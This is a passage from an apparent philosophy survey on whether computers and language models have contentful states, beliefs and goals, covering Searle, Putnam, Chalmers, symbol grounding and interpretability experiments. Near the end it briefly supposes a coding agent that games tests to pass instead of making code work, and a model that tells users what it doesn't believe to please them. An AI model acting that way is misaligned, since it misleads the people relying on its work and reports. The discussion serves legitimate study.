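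This answer is weaker because, on causal theories and teleosemantics, a state can represent a hamburger even if the part of the system that processes the state cannot identify where it came from. No cell in Anna's visual cortex can identify her eyes as the source of its signals.

The argument therefore shows more about understanding than about content. A person can handle symbols without understanding them, but a state can have content that nobody understands, as the states that register depth in Anna's visual system may. To show that the symbols in the room have no original content, Searle needs the premise that form alone never fixes content. Twin Earth gives this premise good independent support, since Oscar and his twin could run the same program while thinking about different liquids. But the program leaves out their connections to their surroundings, and a computer can have such connections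 too.

Searle accepts that a manufactured machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He compares intentionality to photosynthesis and says that which materials could produce intentionality is an empirical question. He observes that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulation of somebody adding two numbers does produce their sum, so before applying the rainstorm example to content, we would have to know whether having content is more like raining or more like adding.

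### A wall that runs a word processor

In 1980 Searle took it for granted that there is a fact about which program a computer is running. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, calls this a mistake. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols, such as 0s and 1s.
2. No physical feature makes something a symbol. Voltages can serve as 0s and 1s, but so can cogs or water in pipes.
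3. So something is a symbol only if somebody treats it as one.
4. So nothing computes except relative to an observer.

Searle claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. A big enough wall, he says, is also running any program that a brain runs. He compares computers to chairs. We might find a rock shaped like a chair, but it wouldn't function as a chair unless somebody used it as one.

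When Anna uses a laptop, she supplies the interpretation. Nobody uses her brain that way. Searle therefore thinks that theories such as Marr's, in which vision computes a description of the scene, need somebody inside the head to read the description. He says the visual system no more computes shape from shading than a nail computes how far to travel into a board.

Searle still thinks that brains have intrinsic content. His claim that computing depends on an observer is a problem only for theories on which that content depends on computation. He grants that a stricter definition of computing could probably exclude the wall, but thinks computing would still depend on an observer.

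### Putnam's rock

In 1988, Putnam tried to prove that every ordinary object runs every program of a simple kind called a finite-state automaton without input. Such a program has a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Suppose a program has two states, A and B, each of which always leads to the other. Starting in A, it goes through ABABA over five steps.

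Now take a rock. Putnam argues that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep affecting it. We can therefore divide five minutes into five stages that don't overlap, and label them:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
| Label | A | B | A | B | A |

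The rock is now in A when it is in s1, s3 or s5, and in B when it is in s2 or s4. After each of the first four minutes, it goes from A to B or from B to A, so it "runs" the program. With different labels, it would run ABCAB equally well. If running the right program were enough for having a mind, the rock would have one.

Putnam argued that a system with inputs and outputs runs every program that would produce its behavior. He did not claim that a rock runs programs with inputs and outputs, because a rock doesn't behave in the right way. If he was right, a theory that explains thinking by the program a system runs could not distinguish Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a list, from a person who works out the same replies.

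### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only one run of the program, and that running a program takes more than going through the right sequence once. If the program has state A lead to state B, the rock must go into B however it came to be in A. But if a cloud had covered the sun, the rock might have gone from s1 into a state with no label. The program may also include steps that don't occur on this occasion, such as a rule that C leads to A. The rock was never in C, so nothing about it corresponds to that rule.

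Chalmers then shows that this requirement is easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. We can match the clock's states to the run that starts from A when the dial is at 1, and to the run that starts from C when it is at 2. If the dial has enough settings, the rock runs any program that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such programs are too simple to describe a mind.

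Programs with inputs are harder to match, but a machine can still match them if it keeps a record of its past inputs. Suppose one machine responds to every number with 0, while another works out whether the number is prime and then responds with 0 whatever the answer. If the first machine also had a dial and a record of its inputs, it would count as running the second machine's program.

Chalmers therefore requires the object to share the program's internal structure. Each state of the program has several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies. An object could meet this requirement without really running the program only if every region recorded the state of every other region at each step. An object with three regions would triple in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would be 3¹⁰⁰ (about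 5 × 10⁴⁷) times as large. Chalmers admits that such an object is logically possible and that he has no exact condition to exclude it.

A later proposal by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini excludes the rock more directly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains, they require that a physical state give us exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the program's state does. If we know only that the program is in A, we can't tell whether this is the first, second or third A, but we can if we know that the rock is in s3.

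Bishop (2002) responds to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a limited time, every open physical system still goes through the same sequence of states as a program's actual run. This is a serious worry if running a program is supposed to produce experience, because it would be odd if what Anna feels now depended on steps her brain never takes. It matters less for content, because whether a state means that the room is cold plausibly depends on what would happen if the room were warm.

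If Chalmers is right, the wall objectively doesn't run WordStar. One object can run several programs, and an observer can choose which to describe, but that choice doesn't affect which programs the object runs. His account doesn't determine what the program's states are about, though, since different sets of things could fit the same structure.

### Computing as a job

On Chalmers's account, almost everything runs some program, even if only a trivial one. Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, proposes the narrower view that a system computes only if its function is to produce strings of symbols or other discrete states from other strings, according to a general rule. Calculators have this function, but hurricanes and stomachs don't.

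Functions also allow for mistakes. A calculator that displays 5 for 2 + 2 because of a faulty chip has added incorrectly. If the calculator had no function, we could say that it had correctly computed something else. Piccinini distinguishes such mistakes from misrepresentation. A machine that sorts strings into alphabetical order can put them in the wrong order whether or not the strings mean anything.

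On this view, a brain could compute without an inner reader, just as a heart pumps without anybody using it as a pump. This answers Searle if the brain has its function independently of observers, but Piccinini doesn't commit to a particular theory of functions. A calculator has its function because people made it for adding, so whether it computes still depends on people's purposes.

Piccinini also separates what a system computes from what its states represent, so his account can't explain content. It may not even determine which function a gate computes. The voltages in Shagrir's gate fit both OR and AND, and Shagrir thinks that only content can determine which of them the gate computes. Piccinini accepts that what a system computes may depend partly on facts outside it but, as the *Review of Physical Computation* reports, denies that these facts have to involve meaning.

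### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

If form doesn't supply content, something has to connect symbols to what they are about. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of meaningless marks you looked up would lead only to more meaningless marks. A code breaker might manage it with the help of a first language and knowledge of the world, but somebody with no other language or source of information would never learn what any of the marks meant. Harnad thinks a purely symbolic model of the mind is in this position.

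His solution starts with the senses and has three stages:

- **Iconic representations** are inner copies of the patterns that things produce on the senses. They let you compare two horses and tell how alike they are.
- **Categorical representations** keep only the features that distinguish horses from other things. A neural network could learn these features from examples and feedback about their names.
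- **Symbols** name the categories, and can then combine. If "horse" and "stripes" are both connected to the senses in this way, "zebra" can mean a horse with stripes. Somebody who had never seen a zebra could then recognize one.

This explains how a few connections to the world could support a large vocabulary, but it explains less well what makes those connections right. A network that picks out horses may also respond to a cow on a dark night, and Harnad relies on feedback to correct such errors. If the feedback comes from people, it raises the same problem as the teacher in Dretske's early theory.

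Harnad doesn't think an icon or a category means anything by itself, any more than the image in a camera does. The symbols have meaning of their own only when the whole system can combine them systematically and can identify and describe what they refer to. He adds that even this wouldn't guarantee the system had captured subjective meaning.

### A thermostat and a chess program

A simple thermostat turns a furnace on when the temperature falls below 70 degrees Fahrenheit, but, as Harnad points out, it doesn't contain that rule explicitly. A digital thermostat can contain such a rule. Suppose its sensor produces a number, which the device stores as 00010010, or 18. The program compares this with a target of 20 and turns on the boiler. The room is actually at 21 degrees Celsius, but the sensor reads low because it is in a draft.

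Now suppose a chess program stores the position of each piece in a list of 64 squares, and its queen is on d1. The main theories treat the two devices like this:

| Theory | The thermostat's 18 | The entry for the queen | What comes from people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Whatever makes the sensor produce 18, including a draft | Whatever input puts the entry there, including a mistyped move | The design of the device, but not what its states mean |
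| Teleosemantics | The room is at 18 degrees | The queen is on d1 | The functions that give the states their content |
| Conceptual-role semantics | Very little, because the number has so few links to other states | A piece that moves as a queen does | The program, but not what its states mean |
| Dennett's interpretivism | Part of a very simple belief that the room is too cold | Part of a belief about the position | The design, much as ours comes from natural selection |
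| Egan's deflationism | The number 18, with *temperature* as a gloss | Numbers, with *queen* as a gloss | The choice of gloss |
| Searle's view | Nothing | Nothing | All the content |

Teleosemantics explains the error most naturally, since the device's function is to keep the room at 20 degrees and it has heated a room that was already warm enough. But it has that function because its designers wanted it to control the temperature. Their plan already had content, so the content of the stored number is at least partly derived from the content of that plan.

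The stored number would go on controlling the boiler even if everyone forgot about the device. On teleosemantics it would also keep its content, because its history would be the same. So the content need not come from users reading it, as it does with figures on a screen. As with Dennett's coin detector, though, the content isn't internally fixed.

Unlike a thermostat with a metal strip, the digital one uses a simple kind of structure. It relies on the order of its numbers, because it works by checking which of two is larger. The chess program uses much more structure. It finds a knight's possible moves from relations among the 64 entries, and it compares positions that may never occur in the game. This fits Ramsey's idea of a representation much better than a sensor that only switches on a lamp does.

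Structure still doesn't settle which game a program is playing. In one simple game, two players take turns choosing different numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to have three that add up to 15 wins. If you arrange the numbers in this square, the winning sets are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

So a program that plays this game well can also play tic-tac-toe without any internal change. As with Shea's device that could multiply or add, how people use the program helps determine whether its states are about numbers or squares. Likewise, the rules in the chess program explain why an entry behaves like a queen, but people's use of the program helps make the entry about chess.

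However, designers don't have to choose everything a computer represents. Suppose a chess program starts with random scores for different positions, plays millions of games against itself, and raises the scores of positions that lead to wins. It may eventually give a high score to a position that its programmers would have considered lost. The programmers gave it the goal of winning, so the score's content still depends partly on their purposes. But the score represents the position as strong because of how earlier games turned out, even if nobody has ever looked at the score.

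## Do the internal states of language models represent the world?

A chess program that plays against itself can learn which positions are strong from the results of its games. But a large language model learns mostly from text that people have written, so its internal states might represent only text.

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, a list that may contain thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through many layers, and each layer can change a token's vector based on the other tokens. The vector for "bat" starts out the same in every text, but after a few layers it may differ between a story about caves and a report on a cricket match. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

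If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its error is

−ln *p*

Suppose a text reads "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.2 has an error of about 1.61, and one that gives it 0.9 has an error of about 0.11. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce such errors.

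Most developers then train the model on feedback about its answers. People compare several answers to the same question and pick the more helpful, harmless and honest ones. A separate network learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to train the model further.

### The octopus and the telegraph cable

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages in English through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the people itself. Its messages about coconuts may be exactly what the other person would have sent, but it has no way of connecting the signals to coconuts. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

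Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) used the name "vector grounding problem" for Harnad's symbol grounding problem as it applies to systems that compute with vectors. In the final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they argue that a model's states can be about things outside language, regardless of how anyone interprets those states. They don't claim that models understand anything or are conscious.

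People use "grounding" for at least five different things:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and what it represents | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and perceptions or movements | *Football* and the movement of kicking a ball |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | What two speakers take a remark to mean | Asking "Which Paris do you mean?" |
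| Epistemic | An expression and stored information | A symptom and an entry in a medical database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière think only referential grounding solves the problem. If the concept *football* gets its content from a representation of kicking, we still need to know what makes that representation about kicking. We also need to know what makes words and database entries about anything. Two speakers must already have thoughts with content to work out what they both mean.

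The 2023 version of the paper illustrates this with an imaginary model trained on recordings of everything that people see, hear and do. The model learns to predict the next moment of a recording, so it connects the word "football" to sights, sounds and movements. The recordings contain much more information about the world than text does, but the model still only predicts recordings, just as a language model only predicts text. The richer data therefore don't by themselves give it reference.

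### What reference would take

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for reference from teleosemantics:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training has selected the state because it carries that information.

Language models can meet the information condition because people write about the world. Most people have never come across enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have read or heard about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in the chain that passes on such information.

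Text can carry information about general facts even if it carries little about the writer's surroundings. People often use a word when the thing it stands for is absent, so the word "coconut" in a text is poor evidence that there was a coconut in front of the writer. But if thousands of independent texts describe Warsaw as the capital of Poland, it very probably is.

The selection condition is harder to meet, because training on prediction rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on training on human feedback. If people prefer accurate answers, this training will preserve states that help the model give them. Those states then have the function of carrying information about the world, and they misrepresent it when they lead to a false answer. A model that often makes things up could still meet this condition,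 just as an animal's alarm can represent predators even if most of its warnings are false.

They also argue, more cautiously, that prediction alone is sometimes enough. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so tracking the situation can be a more efficient way to predict text than memorizing descriptions. They expect this mostly in narrow areas with strict rules, such as board games.

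### Why a camera or a body may not help

On this account, a model trained only on text can have states about the world without a camera or a body. Adding one wouldn't be enough to give a model such states either. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, receives pictures of dogs. But it succeeds whenever it pairs a picture with the right caption, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives its states the function of representing dogs rather than just patterns in the pictures.

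Another example is SayCan, which connects a language model to a robot. If somebody spills a drink, the language model breaks the cleanup into steps, and a separate system moves the robot. The results of the robot's actions never change the language model, so connecting it to the robot doesn't change what its states represent. This resembles Searle's answer to the robot reply, but Searle thought no program could give such a robot's states content, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière think training could. Newer systems learn from images, instructions and the robot's movements together, and training preserves states that help the robot perform its tasks. This connects their states to the world more directly than text alone does.

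### A network that plays Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board, flipping any of their opponent's discs that they trap. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million randomly generated games to predict the next move. It received only lists of moves, not the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

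The researchers then trained a decoder to work out what was on each square from the network's activity. It was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% for an untrained network. As with the cells in the monkey's visual cortex, this alone doesn't show that the network used the information. So the researchers altered the activity to make the decoder read a different disc on one square. The network's predictions changed to suit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes about which moves were legal, compared with 2.68 without the alteration.

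This decoder had to be fairly complex because it classified discs as black or white. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simple linear decoder works if it classifies them as "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent). When they changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the network's activity, the network's predictions again changed to match.

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks trained on Othello games treat different sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same position. A network trained on random games usually did. One trained on championship games often didn't, although it nearly always chose legal moves. So good predictions don't guarantee that a network has a coherent model of the board.

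The experiments support teleosemantics more than a theory based on information alone, because the states affect the network's predictions and probably survived training for that reason. However, a computer generated the 20 million games, so there was no physical board for the states to be about. The states track a position that follows from the moves and the rules. The experiments show that learning to predict can produce states that track something not included in the data, but they don't show that states in an ordinary language model are about cities or uranium.

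### Replacing Texas with California

A later experiment comes closer to that. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a group of features, or patterns in the model's activity, that seemed to represent Texas. When they suppressed these and inserted features from a question about California, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Inserting features for British Columbia instead changed it to "Victoria".

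We would expect this result if the features represent Texas and California. It fits conceptual-role semantics well, because the Texas features link Dallas to Austin, much as a belief about Texas would in a person's reasoning. The system also uses the features, as teleosemanticists require, but the result doesn't show what training selected them for.

The features might still represent the word "Texas" and not the place, though other tests make this less likely for some features. When the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features were active each time, so those features don't track a word in one language. They could still track a pattern found in text in many languages. The researchers also said their methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the successful cases may not be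 typical.

### Do the vectors mirror the world?

In some models, words for similar colors, such as "violet" and "purple", have similar vectors. In others, vectors for historical events line up along a direction in the order the events happened. Williams (2025) asks in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* whether such matches between vectors and the world could give the vectors content. Because matches are easy to find (Newman's objection), Williams applies Shea's two conditions for when a match counts toward content.

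One is that the model's processing must be sensitive to the relations among the vectors. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found some evidence of this in 2024. To answer a question about Poland's capital, a model added a certain vector, which we can call *c*, to its current activity:

activity for "Poland" + *c* → "Warsaw"

When the researchers added the same vector to activity that would have led to the answer "China", the model tended towards "Beijing" instead. Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so it is at most part of how the model finds capitals.

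The match with the world must also explain why the model succeeds. This is a problem for the color example, because people use words for similar colors in similar contexts. The vectors might match the colors only because they match how people write about colors.

A model's training determines which of its answers count as successes. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, the answer "Warsaw" would be false but still the most likely next word. Williams argues that it would therefore remain a success for a model trained only on prediction. It would be a failure for a model trained on feedback, because that training favors true answers.

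Williams also proposes shifting a model's vectors to match either countries' real capitals or the cities most often mentioned with them, and seeing which change improves the model's performance more. The two can differ, since people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. In 2023 Chen and colleagues did part of this experiment. When they moved the activity for a city away from what its real latitude and longitude would predict, two models became much worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't compare this with the effect of changing how well the activity matched patterns in text. They also scored the answers for truth, although both models had been trained only to predict text. The results are consistent with the models using a map of the world, but don't rule out that they use word statistics instead.

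### What carries the content, and in what form?

Mallory thinks it is a mistake to look for a single kind of vehicle in a language model. Some content may belong to directions in the space of vectors, as the order of historical events seems to, and some to the distances between vectors. We should also distinguish what the network stores in its connections from what its activity represents while it processes a text.

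The distance between two vectors can represent something only if the model uses it. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use these distances through components called attention heads. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, so comparing (1, 2) with (3, 1) gives (1 × 3) + (2 × 1) = 5. Some older networks compressed everything they had read into one vector and had no operation for comparing the vectors of different words, so on Mallory's view the relations among those word vectors represented nothing.

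Mallory also thinks that models use several formats. The number that identifies a token is arbitrary, like a name, whereas other vehicles vary systematically with what they represent. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Colin Klein argues that current models can represent complex structures, such as causes and grammar, but in formats that are remarkably simple compared with ours. Both views could be right, since a model might have several simple formats. A state with a simple format can still have complex content, just as a long string of 0s and 1s can encode a map of Poland.

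### Is the content borrowed from people?

People choose the training target, and their judgments decide which answers the model learns to give. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this does not show that all the content belongs to the people who rate the answers, because how a state got its content is a separate question from whether it has any. When a person has learned about uranium from a teacher, their thoughts are about uranium whether or not anyone interprets them.

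This reply works if "intrinsic" means independent of an interpreter, because a state's training history stays the same even if everyone stops reading the model's answers. But the reply doesn't show that the state's content is original. When a rater rewards the answer "Warsaw" because they believe Warsaw is Poland's capital, the content of their belief helps determine what the model's state is about. The state's content may therefore be neither original nor dependent on an interpreter.

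Rhee (2026) defends a similar middle position in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. On Rhee's view, language models may refer to things, but only in a derivative way that depends on how people use language. Rhee also doubts that reference is a single link between a word and an object. Someone who can refer to Paris can usually tell the French city from the one in Texas, accept corrections and keep talking about the same city throughout a conversation. Training on text might give a model a numerical version of many of these connections, though not the memories or experiences that go with them in people.

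### Tracking what people believe

A more serious objection comes from within teleosemantics. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that prediction training gives a model states that represent which words occur together, and that feedback training makes those states represent what people believe rather than the world.

The example of Kraków shows why. If the raters hadn't heard about the new capital either, they would keep rewarding "Warsaw", and training would preserve whatever states produced that answer. Which city is the capital affects training only through what the raters believe, so this is partly the problem of intermediate causes again. Millikan could answer it for the frog because light doesn't feed a frog, but the rater's approval rewards a model whether or not the rater is right.

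One could reply that feedback doesn't always depend on opinion. Developers can reward a model when its code passes a test, whatever raters believe about the code, and raters can look up answers. In such cases the facts explain the reward better than anyone's prior beliefs do. The objection is stronger when raters answer from memory, since a state might then represent what people think the capital is. Even then, the state would be about something outside the text, because people's beliefs are part of the world.

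### Does reference need a living creature?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, thinks the whole debate starts in the wrong place. Cojocariu holds that grounding consists in encounters that matter to a creature, and that language can coordinate with these encounters but can't create them. A cat chasing a mouse tracks the mouse's position and speed closely without any language. A child has seen, touched and heard cats before learning the word "cat", which then joins a connection the child already has with them.

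Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics became credible through cases like the frog, which goes hungry if its detector misfires. Training, however, selects a language model for producing suitable language, so Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world is derived from the raters. If so, no test of a model's language could distinguish real grounding from great skill with words.

Cojocariu is right that a conversation can't settle the matter, as Block's machine with its stored replies suggests. But researchers can also look inside a model and change its states. A model does differ from the frog, since nothing happens to it that resembles going hungry. However, Cojocariu agrees with Hutto and Myin that the cat's connection to the mouse has no content, and thinks content arises when language coordinates with such connections. We would then need a reason to think content can arise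 only in this way, because the example of the child shows only how people usually acquire it.

### Words without intentions

Another argument concerns what models write, and not just their internal states. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reason as follows:

1. What a sentence means on a particular occasion depends partly on the speaker's intentions.
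2. Language models don't have the right kind of intentions.
3. So what they write has no meaning.

Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, so her intention seems to determine what "bat" meant. Hattangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model has no such intention, nothing determines which kind of bat its sentence is about.

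Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that a model doesn't need to know anything about a thing to refer to it. If Lucy's only belief about the mathematician Peano is a false one from a website, she can still use his name to refer to him, because other people use it that way. The words that models learn also have a history of being used by people to refer to things. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor, so a speaker must also intend to use the name as others do.

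This is a good reason to think that some intention is necessary, but they require only a simple one. A speaker has an implicit intention to say something if a thought with that content explains what they say. They deny that models have even this, partly because "bat" has the same vector whatever it refers to. But only the vector a model starts with is the same, because the vectors in later layers depend on the rest of the text. When researchers replace the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento", so an internal state does seem to explain what the model writes. That state is an intention only if it has the right content and a model can have something like beliefs and purposes.

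The argument also has little bearing on the model's internal states. A state in Anna's visual system may represent depth without anyone intending to communicate anything. A model's states could likewise represent cities even if its sentences had no meaning of their own.

### "Representation" as an engineer's word

Nina Poth and Annika Schuster think that AI researchers and cognitive scientists mean fundamentally different things by "representation". According to Sprevak and Fallon, Poth and Schuster find differences in what gives a representation its content, whether it can misrepresent, and how it is used.

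This seems right about much of the field. Engineers often call any vector a network has learned a "representation" without saying what would make it wrong, so we shouldn't infer from the word that a model's states have content. But this loose usage doesn't rule out that some states meet the stricter standard. Neuroscientists also often use the word for a mere correlation, and some of the cells they study may still represent something.

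### Contents unlike ours

If a model's states do have content, it may not match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that it could be partly or wholly "alien", because what training rewards differs from what matters to people. The Othello network is a small example. Researchers first looked for representations of discs as black or white, the categories a spectator would use, but the network's activity was easier to read in terms of "mine" and "yours".

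That difference was easy to put into words, but others may not be. The features that researchers label "Texas" might also respond to things that no single English word covers. Replacing them with the features for California would still change the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". An experiment can therefore confirm that a label is useful for one question without showing that it gives the exact content. Researchers could test a label further by looking for cases where it predicts the wrong answer.

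## Do AI systems have beliefs and goals of their own?

When researchers replaced a language model's features for Texas with those for California, it named Sacramento instead of Austin as the capital. Even if the Texas features represent Texas, the model may not believe anything about Texas. A novelist who makes Houston the capital of Texas has to represent Houston as the capital, but doesn't believe that it is. An internal state is a belief only if it leads its owner to reason and act as if its content were true, fairly reliably and however the question is worded.

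Philosophers distinguish a judgment, which is active at a particular moment, from a belief, which a person keeps even while asleep. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network would hold judgments in its activity and beliefs in the strengths of its connections.

### What each theory asks of a machine

Interpretivists ask whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system explains its behavior well. Dispositionalists ask what the system would do in various circumstances. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. Representationalists require an inner state that has the right content and plays the right part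 in producing behavior.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing systems meet nearly all of these requirements. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues described in 2023. Each inhabitant combines a language model with a file of memories in English. A program gives the model the memories that seem most important, and the model writes a plan for the next day, which it can revise as things happen. One inhabitant started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them all and asked what they would like to do there. It would be hard to say what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

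Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the inhabitant's beliefs and desires with sentences in its files. This fits representationalism, because the program gives each sentence a role in producing behavior. But the sentences are in English, like the words on Anna's shopping list, and they may have meaning only because of how English speakers use them. If so, the inhabitant's beliefs have derived content. The case for original content would be stronger if it relied on states inside the language model.

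Some theories of belief and desire also require consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain experiences, so a system without experiences could at most be a borderline believer. On another theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act out of duty without feeling pleasure. They add that we could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether the aliens were conscious.

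### Are a model's actions stable enough?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein draw the more cautious conclusion that language models have robust internal representations, because the models' states meet conditions from causal, informational, structural and teleosemantic theories. They also reject the idea that models only memorize. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, it first got all the training examples right but did badly on new ones. Later it learned a general method and got rid of what it had memorized. In the Othello experiment, the researchers left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the network played those games just as well.

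Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models also have robust dispositions to act. Some early evidence came from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as the responder after it played the proposer. Coding agents now provide much stronger evidence. They break a large task into steps, edit many files, run tests, and try another approach when one fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a test is failing and wants to fix the program.

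However, users set the agent's goals, and many agents start each session without memory of earlier ones. Raphaël Millière has argued that current training gives models shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, not settled values. The lack of memory seems the least serious of these problems, since Smallville's inhabitants keep memories and a person who can't form new ones still has beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat may be instability, since a small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently. One response is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one agent wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Another is that the model always has the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. This second response needs independent evidence of what the model believes, because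 otherwise one could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

Chalmers suggests asking topic by topic whether a model has beliefs. If a model gives the same answer however people word the question, it plausibly has a belief on that topic, though the belief may be false. If its answer depends on the wording, it may be like a person who half believes something. This approach seems better than giving a single verdict for all topics.

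Researchers can also test whether a model has a particular goal. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn that success at a task is weak evidence of the ability the task seems to require, because a model may have seen similar questions in training or be relying on a superficial pattern. Failure can also mislead. They recommend new, carefully controlled tasks and experiments that alter a model's internal states.

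A coding agent that works until its program passes every test may want the program to work, or may only want it to pass the tests. To find out, researchers could include a test that a broken program would pass, and see whether the agent reports the problem or takes advantage of it. They could then look for an internal state that predicts what the agent will do, and change that state to see whether the behavior changes. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes interventions to distinguish mechanisms that store goals from behavior that only looks goal-directed.

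Some skeptics reply that no test could reveal such a goal, because a language model only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner call this argument the "redescription fallacy" because it treats what training rewarded as a complete description of what the trained model does. Similarly, natural selection favored animals that left descendants, but that doesn't fully describe what an animal is doing when it looks for food.

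### Libraries and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs themselves. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this idea into a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that models are a technology of this kind and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If so, whatever a model writes can only get its meaning from text that people wrote, as a photocopy does.

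This may seem to conflict with the fact that models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word still means something, but if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, like sand blown by the wind into the shape of letters.

The library comparison can allow for new sentences. A program that takes a sentence and replaces its names with others from the collection might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before. The difference is that this program reliably preserves the grammar of the original sentence. Grammar alone isn't enough, because some grammatical sentences are nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model's sentences could be meaningful if they also inherited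 intelligibility from its training text, meaning that somebody could understand them by following the conventions of the language.

The view that a model's words inherit their reference from its training text has more trouble with new names. Suppose a coding agent writes a program, calls it "Marlpit", and later reports that Marlpit has a bug. Nobody had used that word for that program before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from that text. If the agent has intentions, a simple explanation is that it intended to name the program. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if interpretivism is true, such behavior is evidence that models do have beliefs, desires and intentions. They point out that interpretivism doesn't require a believer to be conscious or intelligent.

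A defender of the library comparison could reply that the agent introduced the name with words such as "this program", whose meaning it did inherit. That might explain how "Marlpit" came to refer to the program, but it explains less well why the agent keeps using the name for the same program and opens the right file each time. Interpretivists attribute intentions on the basis of this sort of behavior.

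### Keeping a log of a machine's thoughts

If an AI system has attitudes such as beliefs and goals, it would be useful to know what they are. Chalmers calls the project of explaining AI systems in terms of such attitudes "propositional interpretability". It requires more than identifying the concepts a system is using, because a system using the concepts *delete* and *backup* might be representing that it should delete the backup or that it shouldn't. Even if we knew that it was representing the backup's deletion, we would still need to know whether it believed the deletion had happened or was trying to bring it about.

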